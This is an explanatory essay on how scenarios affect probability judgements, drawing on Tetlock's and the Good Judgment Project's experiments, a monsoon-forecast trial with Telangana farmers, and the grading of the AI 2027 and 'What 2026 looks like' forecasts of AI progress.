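| Has trade between the two countries fallen by a fifth since 2026? | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Have they signed an agreement to cut tariffs? | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 1.29 |

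A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If tariffs and trade both go the way the scenario suggests and there is no agreement, the new odds are

0.25 × 2 × 2.5 × 1.29 = 1.61

which is a probability of 62%. If tariffs rise but trade holds up and there is no agreement, the probability is 29%. If tariffs don't rise, trade holds up and the two governments sign an agreement, it falls to 3%. No single answer settles the matter, but together they can move the planners a long way.

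The planners don't have to wait until 2028 to learn something. Their own figures imply a 36% chance that tariffs will rise (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%). Suppose that forecasters with good records put it at 70% instead. The split would have a probability of 33% if tariffs rise and 12.5% if they don't, so weighting these by the new forecast gives

0.7 × 33.3% + 0.3 × 12.5% = 27%

The planners could therefore raise their estimate from 20% to 27% straight away.

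This arithmetic can easily make people too confident. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the answers are independent once we know whether the split is coming. But higher tariffs reduce trade, so the first two answers will often go together. If they always did, the second would add no information, and the three answers would raise the probability to 39% rather than 62%.

The percentages in the table are also guesses. If a "yes" to each of the first two questions is only 1.2 times as likely when the split is coming, the same answers raise the probability to 32%. People who have spent months on a scenario may easily see every piece of news as evidence for it, so it would be better for someone else to estimate the ratios before any answers are known.

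Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried a version of this approach in *Future Indices*, a 2020 study. The researchers asked a crowd of forecasters about near-term measures and combined the answers to inform a broader policy question. Such a trial can show that people can write the questions and that forecasters will answer them. Over time, Brier scores can also show whether the short-term forecasts are accurate.

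It can't show whether the answers indicate which distant future is coming. Forecasters could predict tariffs perfectly while everyone was wrong about what tariffs imply for trade in 2040. To test that link, researchers would need clusters of questions for many scenarios, and would have to wait to see which scenarios came true. They could get a first answer sooner by writing one-year clusters for five-year scenarios and comparing the resulting probabilities with those of forecasters who had never seen the clusters. Good results would be encouraging, but a cluster that works over five years might still fail over twenty.

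## Experiments on what scenarios do to probability judgements

A question cluster needs a starting probability for each scenario, such as the 20% for a split in trade between the United States and China. Planners who have just spent weeks describing that split may be poor judges of how likely it is. In experiments since the 1970s, psychologists have found that scenarios tend to raise the probabilities people assign, sometimes absurdly, but that a 45-minute course in scenario thinking can make forecasts more accurate.

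### Why detail is persuasive

Every detail that a writer adds to a scenario is something else that has to happen for the scenario to come true. The rule is

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this perhaps "the simplest and the most basic qualitative law of probability". They named the mistake of breaking it the conjunction fallacy.

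Suppose a scenario has three steps: a drought ruins the harvest, food prices double, and the government falls. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.7³, or about 34%. If each 70% is instead the chance of that step considered separately, the chance of all three is 34% only if the steps are unrelated. The steps of a story are usually linked, so the chance could be anything from 10% to 70%, depending on how often they occur together. A reader who finds each step likely can easily conclude that the whole story is likely too.

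Professional forecasters make this mistake as well. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. For a 30% fall in American oil consumption, the mean was 0.22% alone and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

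Each group saw only one of the two statements and had nothing to contrast it with. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* therefore rules out the explanation that people took the plain statement to mean a suspension without an invasion.

The experiment doesn't show which group was wrong, though. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group may not have thought of. In that case 0.47% could have been a sensible estimate and 0.14% too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is little evidence of which estimate was better, because both were below 1%.

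A later experiment avoids this problem because the true answers are known. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students to estimate the share of deaths in the United States due to various causes. Some estimated the share for a broad category, such as natural causes. Others gave separate estimates for its parts, in this case heart disease, cancer and other natural causes.

| | Estimated as one category | Sum of the separate estimates | True share |
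|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | Over 90% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | Under 10% |

Splitting a category into parts raised the students' total estimate in both cases. This made their estimates more accurate for natural causes but less accurate for unnatural ones. Detail draws more attention to a possibility, which helps only if people had been giving it too little.

Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect even without new information. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in a 1978 paper that those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

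The effect depends on how easily people can picture the outcome. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and their colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, imagining them made the disease seem more likely. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made it seem less likely. This is a problem for scenario planners, because how easily a reader can picture a future depends a lot on how well the scenario is written.

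### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

Consultants often sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock tested this on the experts in his Expert Political Judgment project. If the consultants were right, the exercises should have especially helped the hedgehogs, the experts who explained everything with one idea and were badly overconfident.

The economist Bryan Caplan described the results for Econlib (2006). Tetlock had experts imagine ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy, then work through increasingly specific versions of each. For example, Quebec might leave, and then the rest of the country might fragment, with the Maritime provinces clinging to Ontario while Alberta moved closer to the United States.

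Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Like Tversky and Koehler's students, the experts had judged each branch by itself and found some reason to think each could happen.

The foxes, who drew on many ideas and had been the better forecasters, did worse than the hedgehogs in these experiments. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, also report that Tetlock led more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than 1. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the effect was larger for experts than for people outside their field, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of no change. Foxes judging their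 own speciality were therefore the most vulnerable, probably because they knew enough to imagine each scenario in detail and were willing to take each one seriously.

The same willingness helps foxes in other circumstances. LeCompte reports that when events proved foxes wrong, they changed their minds by 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. A fox who responds to evidence will usually forecast better than a hedgehog who doesn't. But the scenarios weren't evidence in this sense, because the experts had invented them themselves and nothing had happened in Canada in the meantime.

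It is less clear that the exercises made the forecasts less accurate. The experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, but LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, and it comes from only two countries. Canada also came close to breaking up, as Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by about one percentage point. If it had passed, the exercise might now be credited with foresight, although a total probability of 158% would have been wrong whatever the result.

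Scenarios about the past reduced hindsight bias. When Tetlock had experts think through other ways events could have gone, they remembered their old forecasts more accurately, though some of the bias remained. However, the probabilities they gave these alternative histories again added up to far more than 100%, and foxes again made the worst mistakes.

### Scenario training in the Good Judgment Project

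Tetlock's later work provides the best evidence in favour of scenarios. In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, the organisers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to an online course in scenarios, an online course in probability or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes. The organisers also randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see how others had forecast, or to work in teams.

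The scenario course taught people to come up with new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them about mistakes Tetlock's experts had made, such as predicting too much change and giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. According to Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, it also had people question their assumptions, identify what was driving events, and use a best and a worst case to set a 95% range. The researchers designed the course to resemble the training that intelligence analysts already received.

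The probability course dealt with base rates, averages, trends and overconfidence instead.

Both courses worked. The table shows average Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, giving equal weight to the three ways of working. The scores use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, on which someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
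|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario training | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability training | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions people chose, Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training was better than no training and that probability training was better still. The gap between the two courses was fairly small, but if they had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap that large less than 3% of the time.

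Nearly all the benefit of scenario training in the table comes from the first week, while probability training helped throughout. The early benefit of scenario training makes sense if scenarios mainly help people think of possibilities they would have missed, since by the last week most people had probably learned of those possibilities from the news. The pattern is only suggestive, because the scores aren't adjusted for difficulty. Mellers and colleagues tested whether training in general made a difference in each of the three periods, but they did not report a test of whether the scenario course helped less as time went on.

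Chang and colleagues later analysed the same year and found no difference between the courses. Untrained forecasters averaged 0.42, and both trained groups averaged 0.38. Their analysis included only forecasters who had tried more than 30 questions, which left 232 people to compare the two courses, while the earlier comparison had more than 1,000. They also looked at people who worked alone, the group in which probability training had its smallest lead in the earlier analysis. A sample of 232 is too small to rule out a modest advantage for either course. The results therefore show that scenario training beat no training, but not that it was as good as training in base rates.

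In the second year, the organisers combined the two courses into one. The combined course improved scores by 12%, compared with 10% and 11% for the separate courses the year before. If the benefits of the two courses had been entirely separate, the combined course should have improved scores by about 20%. The comparison is rough because the questions and many of the people had changed, but it suggests that the two courses taught much the same thing.

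Part of the benefit may have come from extra effort. In the first year, trained forecasters made an average of 1.58 forecasts per question and untrained ones 1.35, and people who returned to a question more often tended to be more accurate. But when Mellers and colleagues controlled for the timing and number of forecasts, both courses still improved accuracy.

In the fourth year, forecasters who had taken the combined course could tick boxes to show which of its principles they had used. Forecasts they explained by comparing the case with similar ones scored 0.17 on average. Those they explained by "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the principle closest to imagining surprising futures, averaged 0.40. In a joint analysis of all the principles, only comparing similar cases had a statistically detectable link to better accuracy. However, the forecasters chose which principles to cite,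 and they may have thought about wildcards mainly when a question was hard.

Three differences might explain why scenarios damaged the judgement of Tetlock's experts but improved that of his volunteers. First, the volunteers were warned about probabilities that add up to more than 1. Second, most of the project's questions were yes-or-no with a single answer box. Someone who gave an event 70% automatically gave its failure 30%, so the total could not reach 158%. Third, the volunteers learned a general habit and applied it to dozens of questions, whereas the experts spent a whole exercise on one country's future. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

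### Ranges, investments and production plans

Businesses more often use scenarios for quantities, such as next year's sales, than for yes-or-no events. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that scenarios can help offset one bias with another. People find detailed stories too believable and are too sure of their own estimates, so a believable story in which sales collapse may persuade an overconfident manager to widen her range of forecasts. In his experiments, business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

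Whether widening a range improves it depends on how overconfident the person was. Under the interval score for 90% ranges, where lower is better, widening a range by 1 at each end always adds 2 points, but it removes 20 whenever the outcome would have fallen outside by at least 1. If a manager's ranges miss by that much 40% of the time, widening them removes an average of 8 points and adds only 2. If they miss 10% of the time, as they should, she breaks even, and if they miss 5% of the time, her score gets worse. Most people are much closer to the 40% case, as Yaniv and Foster's participants were, so a few scenarios are unlikely to make them too cautious.

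*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, reports three field experiments in which freight transport experts judged long-term infrastructure investments before and after considering how the investments would fare in one or more scenarios. Using several scenarios did not reliably make the experts less confident. Instead, their opinion of an investment moved in the direction the scenario suggested, so they liked it more if it did well in the scenario.

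That change is hard to justify. A scenario in which a new port terminal is busy shows what the terminal would be worth if trade grew, which an expert may not have worked out before, but it doesn't show that trade will grow. Someone who wanted the terminal built could influence the experts by choosing which scenarios they read. The experts also came to prefer more flexible investments, which is easier to defend, because an investment that can be changed later is worth more to someone who doesn't know what will happen.

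Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found clearer benefits in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), an experiment with management students. Scenario planning improved the quality of the students' decisions and reduced the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same option is described in terms of gains instead of losses. Neither result concerns probabilities, so the students could still have overestimated the chance of whichever scenario they remembered best.

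In the least encouraging of these studies, Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal (2019) asked people to forecast demand for products and decide how much to produce. Some of them received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario as well as the usual sales data and forecasts. The scenarios could make both the forecasts and the production decisions worse (*When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental to Judgmental Demand Forecasts and Production Decisions*). Readers may not give each of two opposite scenarios the weight it deserves, even though the pair looks balanced. When past sales already contain most of the useful information, a story about the future may only distract from them.

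A decision-maker can also see a range of futures by consulting people who disagree. Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest that investors do something like this. When Tschoegl was an economist for a Swiss bank in Tokyo, his clients consulted several forecasters to get both an average and a sense of the spread. The review's rule of thumb is to consult four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. Suppose the foxes expect an economy to grow by 1.5%, 2%, 2% and 2.5%, the optimist by 5% and the pessimist by −1%. The average is 2% with or without the hedgehogs, but including them raises the standard deviation from 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points.

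The hedgehogs believe what they say, and Tschoegl and Armstrong cite experiments in which sincere dissenters changed people's minds more than devil's advocates did. They add that clients ignore a forecaster who says that something probably won't happen but is worth thinking about. Scenario planners say this about most of their scenarios. But the spread that the rule produces depends on which hedgehogs the client calls, so it is no more a measured probability than a set of scenarios is.

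### Does it help to make the probabilities add up?

The obvious repair for a total of 158% is to divide every probability by 1.58. This produces a consistent set of probabilities, but the scenarios may still have distorted them. Here is an invented expert on Canada:

| | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After dividing by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 80% | 75% | 47% |
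| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 15% | 50% | 32% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 5% | 33% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The expert's probabilities now add up, but she has raised her probability that Canada will break up from 20% to 53% without learning anything new about Canada. If the country stays together, her Brier score on that question (on the 0 to 1 scale) will be 0.28 instead of 0.04.

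Dividing by the total would restore her original answers only if the exercise had raised all of them in the same proportion. That was impossible in her case, because multiplying her original 80% by 1.58 gives more than 100%. The same is true of anyone who starts by giving one outcome more than 63%, as people often do with the status quo. Since the exercises inflated scenarios of change the most, rescaling will usually leave change looking too likely.

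When Tetlock pointed out the problem to his experts, hedgehogs tended to go back to the probabilities they had given before the exercise. Foxes tended to move towards the proportions the scenarios had suggested, much like the expert in the table. Both groups corrected the arithmetic, but only the hedgehogs undid the inflation, and they did so by discarding anything they had learned from the exercise.

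A planner should therefore write down her probabilities before she reads or writes any scenarios. She should change them afterwards only for a reason she can state, such as learning that Quebec could leave Canada without a referendum, and not because the story has become easier to picture.

Sometimes a large change is justified. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram with several major causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People mostly forgot about causes they weren't shown. A scenario about a faulty ignition would have been a valuable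 correction for someone looking at the shorter diagram.

A scenario is most likely to improve a probability estimate that was made by adding up the possibilities somebody had thought of, because a newly imagined possibility was missing from that total. It is most likely to worsen an estimate that came from a base rate, because the past cases already include events that nobody had imagined beforehand.

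In September 2011 the Good Judgment Project's organisers asked forecasters whether there would be a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. There had been one in about 20% of four-month periods, so the best forecasters started at roughly 20% and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which Mellers and colleagues report surprised everyone. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about what someone would get by saying 15% throughout, and did worse than untrained people working alone.

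More imagination would not have given the teams a reason to raise their forecast. If a planner had described that stabbing in September, its chance of happening would have been tiny, and the 20% already covered it along with every other way a confrontation could turn deadly. Raising the forecast to allow for the stabbing would have counted it twice. That would have improved the score on this question but worsened it in the four periods out of five when nobody dies.

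## Monsoon forecasts given to Indian farmers

Most of the experiments on scenarios asked only for written answers, so they reveal little about how people act on a rough forecast when their own money is at stake. Burlig, Jina and colleagues tested this with farmers in Telangana, a state in southern India, in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024). They offered some farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, then recorded what all the farmers in the study planted, spent and earned.

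### Why the date matters

Telangana gets about 80% of its rain during the monsoon. The rains arrive in early to mid-June on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 days. Farmers have to decide how much land to plant and which crops to grow before they know when the rain will come.

A late monsoon shortens the growing season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, uses Indian crop records for 1997 to 2022 to estimate the damage. If the monsoon comes three weeks late, rice yields fall by 2 to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6%, even if total rainfall is the same. A farmer who expects early rain therefore has a reason to plant more, especially cotton.

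### A forecast with a two-week window

Ordinary weather forecasts simulate how today's weather will develop, and they don't work well more than a week or two ahead. A forecast made a month ahead has to rely on conditions that change more slowly. Forecasters can use these to estimate whether the monsoon will be early, normal or late, but not to predict the day it will arrive.

The forecast in the trial came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which issues it about 40 days before the monsoon starts. For 2022 it predicted that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, within one *karte*, a local unit of time lasting about two weeks. This was close to the average date, so the forecast was in effect "normal".

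"Likely" is vague, but the researchers also told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the actual start in 37 of the past 50 years, or 74%. Guessing the average date every year would have been much less accurate. If arrival dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 days, that guess would be within a week about 27% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5 weeks, which is typical of a single Indian district, it would be within a week about half the time.

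The forecast was also clear whichever way a farmer defined the start of the monsoon, because it gave dates for the first rain, for a dry spell from 20 to 29 June, and for the continuous rain after it. A farmer who doesn't count rain that is soon followed by a ten-day dry spell would say that this monsoon started at the end of June rather than in the middle.

### Measuring beliefs with beans

The researchers chose 250 villages in two districts, excluding those with a lot of irrigation. They randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to get neither. About 1,240 households took part. More than 85% of those offered the forecast accepted it.

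In May 2022, before giving anyone the forecast, the researchers handed each farmer ten beans to distribute across the *kartes*. Farmers first placed one bean for each of the past ten years to show when the monsoon had arrived. They then moved the beans to show when they expected it that year. Six beans on one *karte* meant a 60% chance that the monsoon would arrive in it. Some farmers expected the monsoon as much as four weeks earlier than others, and nearly half of the variation was between farmers in the same village.

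The researchers repeated the exercise in June. Farmers in the villages with no offer were now wrong by an average of 0.70 *kartes*, or about ten days. In the forecast villages, the average error was 26% smaller, or about two and a half days less. The 95% range for this improvement runs from almost nothing to about five days. Farmers offered insurance, who had received no information, didn't become noticeably more accurate.

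### What farmers did with the news

Farmers who had expected a late monsoon learned from the forecast that the season would probably be better than they had thought, while those who had expected an early one learned from the same forecast that it would probably be worse. The researchers divided farmers into three equal groups by when they had expected the monsoon, and compared each group with similar farmers in villages that got no offer.

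The table shows the differences, with 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors. The percentages are relative to the average farmer in the villages with no offer.

| | Bad news (had expected early rain) | Little news | Good news (had expected late rain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | −22% (−37 to −8) | −3% (−17 to +10) | +21% (−1 to +42) |
| Spending on seeds, labour and other inputs | −9% (−31 to +13) | −4% (−21 to +13) | +31% (+5 to +56) |
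| Farm profit | −$401 (−863 to +61) | −$119 (−499 to +261) | −$65 (−740 to +610) |
| Profit from other businesses | +$80 (−69 to +229) | +$17 (−77 to +112) | −$44 (−221 to +133) |

This is good evidence that a coarse forecast can change decisions. Farmers who got good news planted more and spent more, and the share growing a cash crop such as cotton was 17 percentage points higher. Farmers who got bad news planted less. The average effect on planting was almost zero because the increases and decreases cancelled out.

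The width of the forecast limited what the study could measure. The researchers had planned to compare only two groups, farmers who got good news and farmers who got bad news. But about 40% of farmers had expected the monsoon within the forecast's range of dates, so for them the forecast was neither good nor bad news. The researchers switched to three groups after seeing this, but an analysis without groups gave similar results.

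Farmers who received good news responded surprisingly strongly. The forecast raised their investment by 0.31 standard deviations, although it shifted the average farmer's expected date for the monsoon by only about three days. By comparison, among farmers with no forecast, those a quarter of the way from the late end of the range of expectations invested 0.14 standard deviations less than those a quarter of the way from the early end. The response to the forecast may have been larger because it also made farmers more certain, or the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

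### Did better information mean more money?

The effect on income is much less clear. Floods hit Telangana in early July, and farmers who had planted more had more to lose. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, good news raised farm profits by about $500, but the 95% range runs from a loss of about $520 to a gain of about $1,510. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and leaving out farmers who lost crops may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

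The results for the bad-news group are harder to explain. These farmers cut back before a season with normal rains, and their farm profits were about $400 lower than those of similar farmers with no forecast. Yet they also had the largest gain on an index of consumption, assets and savings, at 0.14 standard deviations. Across all farmers offered the forecast, the index rose by 0.06 standard deviations and food spending by 7%, but the evidence for the food spending increase was weak once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

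Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that one season's profits are the wrong test of a forecast's value. A cautious farmer might use a forecast to choose drought-tolerant seeds that yield less in most years. Her average profit would fall, but she would be better off for avoiding the risk of ruin. They recommend checking whether farmers change their decisions in response to a forecast, since people who understand it will do so only if they expect to benefit.

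This is a reasonable test only if the forecast is good and farmers understand it, because a misread forecast can lead them to make worse decisions.

The trial also covered only the 2022 season, when the forecast was right, so its results can't be used to estimate how much farmers lose when the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is right in 74% of years, farmers gain overall only if the average loss from a wrong forecast is less than about 2.8 times the average gain from a right one.

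### Why farmers could trust it

The forecast's record gave farmers a good reason to trust it, although it was less impressive than it sounds. The method was first published in 2016, so the researchers reconstructed most of the 50-year record by applying the method to old climate data. Such a test can overstate a method's accuracy if its designers adjusted it to fit the same years. Farmers also heard that the forecast had been right in all of the past ten years. A method that is right 74% of the time would get ten in a row right about 5% of the time, so the longer record is a safer guide to its accuracy.

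Farmers could also check the forecast within weeks. Their trust in it rose during the season, and those hit by the floods trusted it at least as much as the rest. They seem to have understood that it was about when the rain would start, not how heavy it would be in July. If the forecast had been a vaguer one of a "good monsoon", people would have argued after the floods about whether it had come true.

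### Messages to 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The year before, a pilot by the non-profit Precision Development (PxD) and its partners had targeted over 9 million farmers in five states, according to PxD's *Monsoon Forecast Dissemination 2024*.

The new forecasts, issued every week, gave the probability that the rains would start in each of the next four weeks for 28 areas, each just over 200 km across. Aitken and colleagues defined the start as the first five-day wet spell that brought enough rain and had no ten-day dry spell in the following 30 days. They preferred probabilities to a simple "not in the next two weeks" because farmers act at different probabilities, depending for example on whether the family has another income.

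The system combined two AI weather models, from Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model of what farmers already know. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers compared six AI models before choosing these two.

The statistical model takes into account that farmers know whether the rains have started, which people often overlook when judging forecasts. In one part of India, historical records give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. But they start after 26 June in only about 21% of years, so if they have not started by then, the chance that they will start in the next week is 9 out of 21, or a little over 40%. A forecast that improves on the 9% estimate may still be less informative than what farmers could work out for themselves.

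The AI models alone didn't reliably beat this statistical model more than a week ahead, but the combined system did. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, its Brier scores for the coming week were about 15% better than the statistical model's, and the advantage shrank gradually over four weeks. It was also well calibrated.

In 2025 the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasting system was about as accurate as in a normal year, while forecasts based on historical dates did badly. This is encouraging, but it covers only one season, and in seven of the 28 areas the rains had started before the first message went out.

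It is less clear what farmers did with the messages. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised test in the state of Odisha, where farmers in some district subdivisions were sent voice calls as well as texts. The researchers surveyed 2,058 farmers, but PxD marked the experiment as completed and posted no results. Any results would show only what the calls added, because the comparison group was sent the texts too.

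Michael Kremer, an economist who co-founded PxD and worked on the forecasts, estimated that they probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends, according to PxD's *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*. Text messages are so cheap that this could be true even if the average farmer gains very little, but the profit figures from the Telangana trial are too uncertain to confirm it.

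The government planned to bring the forecasting in-house for 2026 (AgriTimes, *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*). In May, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI model (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes forecasts sent by WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images.

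In 2026, the India Meteorological Department expected the monsoon to reach Kerala, on India's southern tip, by 26 May, five days early. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that the monsoon was delayed and the June rains were erratic, which left farmers less time to sow. Even a correct forecast for Kerala would have been little help to farmers elsewhere, because the date the monsoon arrives there has almost no correlation with the date it arrives in the rest of the country.

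### Events without a yearly record

The monsoon comes every year, so forecasters can test a method against decades of rainfall records. Rare political and technological events leave no comparable record. Even among the 20 or so countries in Tetlock's 25-year nuclear forecasts, only three became new nuclear powers.

Reconstructing a record is also harder, because experts judging past cases are prone to hindsight bias. Researchers can test a statistical model on past cases of fairly common events, such as coups, but there may be no similar enough cases for a technology that nobody has built before.

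The trial's method would still be useful for such events. Researchers could ask officials what they expect, give a random half of them a forecast, and see whether it changes their plans, without waiting decades for the outcome. This would show whether the forecast was clear enough to act on and whether it differed from what officials already believed. But researchers couldn't treat a change of plan as an improvement, as Aitken and colleagues do with farmers, because a confident but mistaken forecast would change plans too.

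## The AI 2027 scenario and numerical forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have no past cases of advanced AI from which to build a track record, so they have relied on trends, expert panels and scenarios. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo started after leaving OpenAI. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as the company uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027, AI takes over the company's coding and then the rest of its research, and by the end of the year it far exceeds human ability.

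Many of the claims in *AI 2027* are exact. It predicted that by mid-2025 AI would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and that the leading company would be earning $55 billion a year in 2026. Other claims are vague, such as that companies would update their models "frequently". Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors knew of no good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

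### A looser story from 2021

Kokotajlo had tried this once before, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, in the essay *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He described 2022 as realistically as he could, supposed that it had all happened, and wrote 2023 the same way, continuing to 2026. He admitted inventing details to keep the story going and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. By the conjunction rule, each detail made the whole story less likely, but readers could still check the details one by one.

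He expected companies to turn language models into chatbots in 2022 and, by 2025, to focus more on letting models work for longer before answering than on making them bigger. He expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026. These forecasts were all close to what happened. But he was wrong to expect that AI propaganda and censorship would have split the internet into separate territories by 2026, with conservative Christians running their own email client and social network.

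*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the predictions for the first three years, using the categories Arb had used for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein:

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Kokotajlo was right on 19 of 35 predictions, or 54%. Asimov was right on 35% by the same standard, but he was looking about 36 years ahead. Kokotajlo's accuracy fell from 78% to 44% in three years. The grades are rough, since the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition.

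In an interview with Clara Collier (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*), Kokotajlo said he had made his predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be for the technology of 2021, and that he had been lucky with the exact years. He thought he had probably been wrong about propaganda, but that its effect might have been as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. He had never said how to measure that effect, so even he couldn't grade the prediction with confidence.

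### Turning a story into a yardstick

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, is part of a four-step forecasting method. The forecasters write a detailed story of how they think the future will go, and then they wait. Next, they check whether events are roughly following the story and, if so, how fast compared with it. Finally, they move their forecasts earlier or later to match.

If an event comes m months after publication in the story, and real progress runs at a pace p, the new forecast is

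date of the event = date of publication + m ÷ p

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen roughly 32 to 49 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

This calculation assumes that events follow the scenario's path at a different speed. That is a strong assumption, because in the scenario AI speeds up its own development and most of the change comes near the end. The pace in the slow early months is therefore weak evidence about the pace later.

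The authors have published four readings so far:

| Date in 2026 | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Progress on the scenario's measurable claims | About 65% of the scenario's pace |
| July | The same, with more data | About 75% |
| 16 August | The same, without some older claims | 70–90% |
| 10 November | How much AI is speeding up AI progress | Five months ahead of the scenario |

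The February reading comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It depends on how they averaged 15 measurements, seven of which concerned computing power. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging the 15 directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred categories because computing power would otherwise dominate. That is sensible, but the choice matters because AI would automate all coding in about April 2028 at 58% and in about May 2027 at 84%.

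One of the measurements, the length of coding task (in human working time) that AI can complete 80% of the time, was ambiguous. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the 2025 forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph shown to readers, which contained an error.

They judged most of the scenario's qualitative claims to be on track. AI agents had appeared, were often unreliable and had struggled to gain wide use, while coding agents had spread quickly. The main error was giving OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, when the real gap between the top American companies was at most about two months. Some of the correct claims were easy to get right, and they conceded that their description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

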